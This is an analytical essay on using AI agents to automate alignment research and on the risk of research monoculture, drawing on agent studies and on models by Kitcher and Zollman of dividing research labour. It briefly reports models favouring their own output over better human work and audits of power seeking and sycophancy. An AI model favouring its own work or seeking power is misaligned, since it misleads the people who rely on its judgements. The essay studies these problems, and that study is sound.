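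The agents produced more unusual methods in two further runs, where they could test a proposal only if a language model rated it surprising enough. The best methods from these runs matched or beat the earlier ones on the benchmarks. In the audits, the unusual method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. These results suggest that the agents had sometimes missed better methods by sticking to familiar ones, though two cases are too few to show that novelty helps in general.

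These results support automating research on measurable problems, but they don't show which problems deserve the effort. People chose the benchmarks and the ten failures, and they chose the failures partly because researchers had already studied them widely. Chen and colleagues contrast these failures with problems that are harder to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge, which Alice gave up on in Wentworth's story. Making research on measurable problems much easier could lead to the kind of monoculture that Messeri and Crockett warn about.

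Automation could also have the opposite effect. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study from 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues hope that agents will take over well-specified problems and leave people free to work on vaguer and riskier ones. That depends on whether anyone pays researchers to work on the vaguer problems.

### Do different starting points help?

If agents tend to converge, an obvious remedy is to start each one somewhere different. The two Anthropic studies disagree about whether this works.

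Wen and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels. They measured the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting existing methods. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

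Those nine agents had each started with a different research direction. Nine others without assigned directions improved more slowly and finished with worse results. This second group soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions. Some of the successful ideas came from directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, which is a reason not to choose what agents try by expert opinion alone.

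Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found that the two groups did about equally well. Human ideas may still have helped both groups, because both read the same literature, most of it presumably written by people.

Chen and colleagues also tested varied starting points directly, on jailbreaks. In some teams, each of the five agents started with a different human idea. In others, all five shared one idea, and the remaining teams had none. The researchers sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured variety by entropy. An entropy of H bits means that the methods are as varied as if they were spread evenly over 2^H families. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits (3.7 families), compared with 1.5 bits (2.8 families) for teams that shared one. The difference disappeared within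 about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, every type of team was at about 0.4 bits (1.3 families).

The later study is more reliable on this point because it ran each type of team seven times, while Wen and colleagues ran each type once. However, the test with five ideas covered only one failure in one small model. The agents could also abandon their assigned idea after a fair try, and a shared leaderboard showed them what was working for others. Jailbreaks may have one best family of solutions within 30 minutes of training, whereas weak-to-strong supervision may have several.

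A good score doesn't guarantee that a method will work elsewhere. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They think they may not have adapted the method well enough. But if agents build on whatever leads a leaderboard, many could adopt a method like this before anyone discovers its limits.

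### Questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two open-ended questions from unpublished papers and asked those papers' authors to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and computing power for experiments.

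The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses were similar to the authors' own. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had settled on an approach too early. In the personas project, the agent planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods. When the first method produced some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. In the other project, the agent dropped each of its hypotheses after a failed experiment and decided to write a paper about a negative result.

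The agents began with their most ambitious ideas but tested them on small datasets, so they tended to reject the best ones first. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they mostly responded to its criticism by adding caveats instead of reconsidering the approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credits unspent.

Agents may give neglected ideas a small first test, but repeating the test is less informative if the agents share the same weaknesses. Suppose an idea works, but a small experiment has only a 30% chance of showing it. If three agents test it independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7³, or about 34%. If they all use the same data and the same weak design, the chance is closer to 70%. If all three miss it, the literature would contain three papers reporting that a good idea had failed, and later agents might not try it again.

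The agents also cited fewer papers than the original authors did, with 16 and 36 references compared with 52 and 69. If this is typical, and agents mostly leave out the less famous papers, their citations will be more concentrated than those of human authors.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. However, repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

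Newer models still have some of these habits. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% in October 2026. A second round in November included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

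The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If agents do the same with papers, replacing citation counts with an agent's judgement of quality could unfairly favour AI-written work. But Epoch's tasks aren't alignment experiments, so the results show general habits rather than what agents would do in this field.

### Can measurable work lead to the rest?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about automation. His 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes empirical research, which people can check much like other science, from conceptual research, which is harder to judge. Agents could do the empirical work first. Their results might then help people supervise the conceptual work, for example by showing how behaviour a model learns on one task carries over to others.

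Bowkis and colleagues base their scenario partly on this essay and agree that understanding how training carries over is one of the main routes to success. But they think relying on it is circular. Suppose developers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the training may not help, and the developers have no independent way to check.

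Chen and colleagues' results support the first step of Carlsmith's plan by showing that agents can do useful empirical work. Nobody has yet shown that this work makes conceptual research easier to supervise. If it does, agents will need the conceptual literature when they begin that research, and a citation ranker would be a poor way to select it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research that people completed after the agents' training data ended. Researchers could test rankers the same way, by giving some agents a citation-ranked reading list and others a more varied one, then seeing which group came closer to the results that people found. Such a test would still favour questions that people had managed to answer.

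### Spreading ideas across researchers

Most assistants choose each user's suggestions without accounting for what other users receive. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DivAlign, a system that treats suggestions across users as a portfolio. It is designed to give each researcher an idea that suits them but differs from everyone else's.

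In a small pilot study, Xu and colleagues asked a language model for one research idea for each of 24 AI researchers, based on a short biography and a list of publications. Four of the researchers got nearly the same idea as a colleague. The model had pointed both pairs to measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis, which Xu and colleagues call "a high-citation theme".

DivAlign first writes a more detailed profile of each researcher and generates five ideas to match. A language model scores how well each idea fits, based on whether the researcher could carry it out, understand the relevant literature and learn something new. The system then assigns one idea at a time, choosing the highest value of:

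fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest idea already assigned

Suppose one idea has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 to an idea someone else has received, which gives it a value of 0.66. A second idea with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.45 has a value of 0.69, so the researcher gets the second one.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 95 researchers from five areas of AI. When each researcher got their best-fitting idea, the average similarity between an idea and its nearest neighbour was 0.663. With the penalty, it fell to 0.608, while the average fit barely changed, from 0.774 to 0.773. Without the penalty, a stronger language model produced ideas that were more alike than the weaker model's, with a nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.689.

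The ideas' fit to each researcher fell by a tiny amount, but language models from the same family both wrote the ideas and judged the fit. In a blind comparison, 16 AI researchers more often preferred DivAlign's sets of ideas to those from the simpler method in the pilot, for both quality and variety. Nobody carried out the ideas, and none of the five areas was AI alignment.

A company that runs a hundred research agents could use such a penalty more easily than a whole field could, because it controls all the agents' instructions. It would probably have to keep applying the penalty throughout the project, since the effect of different starting points wore off quickly in Chen and colleagues' jailbreak test. The penalty also compares the agents' ideas with one another, not with the existing literature, so the company could still get a hundred distinct variations on a popular approach.

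## How much variety of approach a research field needs

Spreading researchers across approaches means that some of them have to work on ideas that look less promising. If those ideas are bad enough, a field loses nothing when a ranking hides them. Philosophers of science have studied when variety is worthwhile, mostly with simple mathematical models. In these models, variety helps when a problem is hard and extra people on the favourite approach add little. It helps much less when the evidence is clear or time is very short.

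### Kuhn's essential tension

Kuhn, who gave the word "paradigm" its modern sense, thought that good scientists have to work within a tradition while staying ready to break with it. He called this the essential tension. Knuuttila and Loettgers quote him in *Productive Tension* as writing that the best research requires the ability to bear a tension that can become "almost unbearable".

In a 1959 passage reproduced on the website Art & Organism, Kuhn argued that work within a deeply ingrained tradition seems to produce more "tradition-shattering novelties" than work without shared standards. People who share methods and expectations keep returning to the same difficulties, where a theory's failures become obvious. Similarly, the DeepMind team that reported weaknesses in sparse autoencoders had worked on them heavily.

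On Kuhn's view, convergence can lead to new ideas, as long as somebody follows up the failures. But *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) points out that his argument assumes individuals working in isolated disciplines. The argument also assumes that a field has shared standards for what counts as a failure, and many alignment researchers think their field lacks them.

### Why a community should back more than one idea

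In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) considers how a research community should divide its work among theories, rather than which theory an individual scientist should choose. Eighteenth-century chemists were divided between Lavoisier's new chemistry and the older theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 51 to 49 just before noon on 23 April 1787, and that an experiment by Lavoisier then reverses the odds. If every chemist always worked on the better-supported theory, they would all switch theories at noon. Each chemist's choice would be reasonable, but nobody would be working on the other theory, which was almost as likely to be true.

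Kitcher thinks a minority can be useful even when the odds are much worse. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents. But a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift, which turned out to be right.

To work out how many people should do this, Kitcher considers a community with two methods for solving the same problem. The chance that a method succeeds depends on how many people use it:

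chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here n is the number of researchers working on a method, p is its chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly its chance of success rises as researchers are added. Each additional researcher raises that chance by less than the one before. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the chance that at least one does is the sum of their individual chances.

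Suppose there are ten researchers and k is 0.3. The favoured method has a p of 0.5 and the other has 0.3.

| Researchers on the favoured method | Researchers on the other | Chance that one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 47.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 54.4% |
| 8 | 2 | 59.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 62.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 62.1% |

Moving the first researcher lowers the favoured method's chance of success by less than one percentage point and raises the other's by almost eight. If both methods could succeed independently, the six-to-four split would still give about a 54% chance of success. Moving one researcher would be worthwhile even if the second method's p were only 0.04.

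A very small community should still concentrate on one method. With two researchers, both should use the favoured method, which gives 22.6%, compared with 20.7% if one works on each method. Splitting becomes better once there are three researchers.

The result also depends on how returns change as more people join an approach. Some approaches may achieve little until enough people work on them, a case Kitcher also considers. If a method needs all ten researchers to reach its full potential, putting everyone on the favourite gives 50%, while a six-to-four split gives about 43%. If four are enough, the same split gives 80%. An assistant that sends one reader to each neglected approach could therefore waste those readers' time, whereas a group that moved together might succeed. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help because their students move with them.

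### Why ambition can spread people out

Scientists don't have to be altruistic for a community to divide its work well. Kitcher imagines researchers who only want to win a prize, and who have equal chances of winning it if their method succeeds. A crowded method is less attractive to them because more people share the chance of winning. In the example above, ten such researchers would settle at seven on the favourite and three on the other, which gives 61.7%, only one percentage point below the best possible result.

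Ambitious researchers spread out across approaches when they compete for a single prize, but they could crowd together in a field that rewards citations. Another researcher on the same approach is a rival who may also cite its existing papers. If a ranker then shows highly cited papers to more readers, joining a popular approach becomes even more rewarding.

Kitcher's calculation assumes that researchers roughly know each method's prospects and can recognise a correct answer. Both assumptions are reasonable for Kitcher's main example, finding the structure of a molecule, but much less so in a field where researchers disagree about what success would look like.

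### When sharing results spreads mistakes

Researchers also learn from one another how promising an approach is. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, asked whether they can share too much information.

Zollman starts with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They already understand the old treatment, and using it gives them no information about the new one. Researchers A, B, C and D put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only C and D test the new one.

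The new treatment is better, but both tests go slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. After everyone has seen both results, the probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four are below one half, so nobody tests the new treatment again and the community never discovers its mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

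If D had not seen C's result, D's probability would have fallen only to about 0.56. D would have run another test, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated groups of three to ten researchers 10,000 times for each arrangement. The researchers began with random beliefs, tested whichever option they preferred, and updated on their own results and their neighbours'. In a complete network, everyone saw everyone else's results, while in a cycle each researcher saw only those of two neighbours. A simulation ended when everyone had chosen the worse option or was almost certain of the better one.

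Researchers in the complete network agreed faster, but they agreed on the worse option more often. A run of unlucky results reached all of them at once, whereas in a cycle some researchers didn't hear about it and kept testing. In groups of six, about four times as many researchers changed their minds after disappointing results in the complete network as in the most reliable one.

### How often this happens

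*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a wider range of conditions. Zollman's options had been almost identical, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. For groups of ten that each ran 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%.

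The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs and the cycle found it in all of them. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network, and few people would wait that much longer for less than one percentage point of extra reliability.

Limiting communication therefore helps mainly when there are few researchers, each round produces little data, and the options are hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in these simulations, but they think the narrow conditions it requires should make people less worried about well-connected communities. For hard problems, they suggest it would be better for some researchers to keep testing an option that looks worse, or for the community to demand more evidence before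 abandoning it. Both remedies preserve variety while letting everyone see all the data.

This objection supports citation ranking less than it first seems to. A complete network is reliable in large groups because every researcher sees every result. A citation ranker may show everyone the same few papers and hide the rest. If the results in those papers were misleading by chance, all readers would be misled without seeing the additional data that usually corrects such errors.

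The more general finding, that temporary variety helps, has held up better. Zollman (2025), reviewing this research in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that varied opinions or behaviour have consistently helped with difficult problems in models and experiments. Variety makes little difference on easy problems, because individuals are likely to solve them alone. In several experiments, groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when their members saw less of one another's work.

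Many of these studies treat research as a search across a landscape, where height represents how good an approach is. Anyone who keeps walking uphill on a smooth landscape reaches the top, but on a rugged one they can get stuck on one of many small peaks. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) models a rugged landscape by treating a research strategy as a list of decisions, with the value of each depending on several others. A change that improves one part of a project can then make the rest worse.

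*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* compares ways of searching such a landscape. Communities made up only of "followers", who favor what others have already discovered, did worse than communities of scientists who ignored each other. Followers are the agents in these models most like readers who rely on popularity, but the result depends on the simulation's particular rules for following.

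Researchers can follow one another without harm if they are following sound work. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) gave groups of AI agents the same tasks and starting answers, and changed only who could communicate with whom. The agents' answers became less varied as they interacted, but whether concentrated influence helped depended on which agents and information it amplified. By the same reasoning, a ranker that concentrates attention could help a field if it favors correct but unpopular results, or harm it if it favors popular mistakes.

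Variety also becomes a problem if it lasts too long. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that preserve variety can keep a community from quickly adopting a theory that works. Zollman adds that some of these mechanisms can divide a community into hostile camps. But people left to themselves may explore too little, because exploring an unpromising option disadvantages the person who does it and benefits everyone else.

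### What happens as fields grow

Citation data suggest that the most cited papers are harder to displace in large fields than in small ones, even though larger communities should find it easier to support several approaches. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 across 241 subjects.

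"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" found that the ranking of a subject's 50 most cited papers changes less from year to year when the subject publishes more papers. The predicted correlation between one year's ranking and the next was 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000, where 1 would mean that the order stayed the same. The most cited papers also received a larger share of citations in larger fields. In electrical engineering, the top 0.1% received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year and 5.7% when it published 100,000.

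Papers that reached the top also got there faster in larger fields. Among those published in 1980, the median time to reach the top 0.1% was nine years in a subject with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a subject with 100,000. In a large field, a paper seems to become famous almost immediately or not at all, and ranking by momentum would reinforce that pattern.

Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Readers with too many papers to consider may fall back on the ones they know, and authors then have to relate their work to those papers to get it noticed. New ideas may also arrive so quickly that they compete with each other before any can gain a following.

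However, the data can't show that growth made the rankings more fixed. Fields usually get older as they grow, and a field that finds productive ideas may both attract more researchers and keep citing the same papers. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself over time and controlled for the year. After these adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers was associated with a rise of only 0.09 in the correlation, about the same as 15 years of ageing. The uncontrolled figures imply a rise of almost 0.25, so size may account for little more than a third of the apparent effect.

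Another of their tests makes the overload explanation more plausible. When a field published ten times as many papers, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%. Experienced researchers changed their habits too, so the pattern doesn't come only from newcomers with different training.

A field can also keep progressing while its list of top papers stays fixed. The most cited paper in molecular biology has been the same since 1982, yet Chu and Evans accept that few people would call the field stagnant. That paper describes a way to measure protein, and researchers can keep using a method while their ideas change completely.

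The study didn't measure how people searched for papers, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of volume. If volume is the cause, AI agents that write papers in bulk could move a small field like alignment towards the conditions in the largest fields much sooner than hiring people would.

### Concentration when time is short

Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field is too concentrated. *Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. Common answers included too little independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical argument. The first is a reason for more variety, while the second suggests that some of the existing variety wasn't worth having.

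People who want more parallel approaches argue that nobody knows which one will work. Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, recalled that many people once expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because it was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. Filan thought people might be making the same mistake with language models. These models have since become far more capable, which makes his example less persuasive.

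Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time. Two of them thought the field should focus on that possibility however likely it was, because language models already existed for researchers to study. The write-up compares this to dealing with an oncoming truck before heart disease, even though heart disease may be the more likely cause of death. The interviews included nobody from MIRI, an organisation long associated with theoretical alignment work, so they probably understate support for other approaches.

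Short timelines strengthen the case for concentration. If halving the time halves k in the example with ten researchers, the best split moves from six and four to seven and three. With a tenth of the time, all ten should work on the favourite, because even together they won't get far enough for their returns to diminish.

The cost of being wrong pulls in the other direction. Kitcher also considers a choice between two theories, one of which is true. Working on both is better if:

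p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Here q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each theory is true, and p is the chance that the true one overcomes its current problems. Putting everyone on the true theory is worth u₁, putting everyone on the false one loses the same amount, and settling the question after dividing the field is worth u₂. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, p is 0.5 and u₁ is 100. Putting everyone on the more probable theory is then worth 20 on average. If a divided field can still produce an answer worth 80, dividing it is worth 40 on average. If the answer would come so late that it is worth only 30, dividing the field is worth 15, and concentrating is better.

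But a shared mistake in alignment could do much more harm than a shared success does good. If putting everyone on the false theory loses 200 instead of 100, concentrating is worth −20, and dividing the field is better even if the answer comes late. So people who agree that time is short can still disagree about whether to concentrate, because they may differ on how bad a shared mistake would be.

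Another argument for concentration is that an approach that has failed to attract researchers for years may have failed because it doesn't work. Approaches that grow because their experiments succeed deserve more people, and citations would then reflect a real difference in merit. In the example, though, some researchers should still work on the alternative unless its p falls below about 0.034, which would take fairly decisive evidence. Whether alignment has evidence that strong depends on how much tests on today's models reveal about later ones, and on whether the neglected approaches ever had a fair trial.

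Automated research could let a field pursue a variety of approaches even when time is short. Under Kitcher's formula, a hundred researchers with a tenth of the time should split in almost the same proportions as ten with the full time, with about 59 on the favoured approach and 41 on the alternative. For AI agents, the calculation holds only if additional agents contribute something new instead of repeating one another's mistakes.
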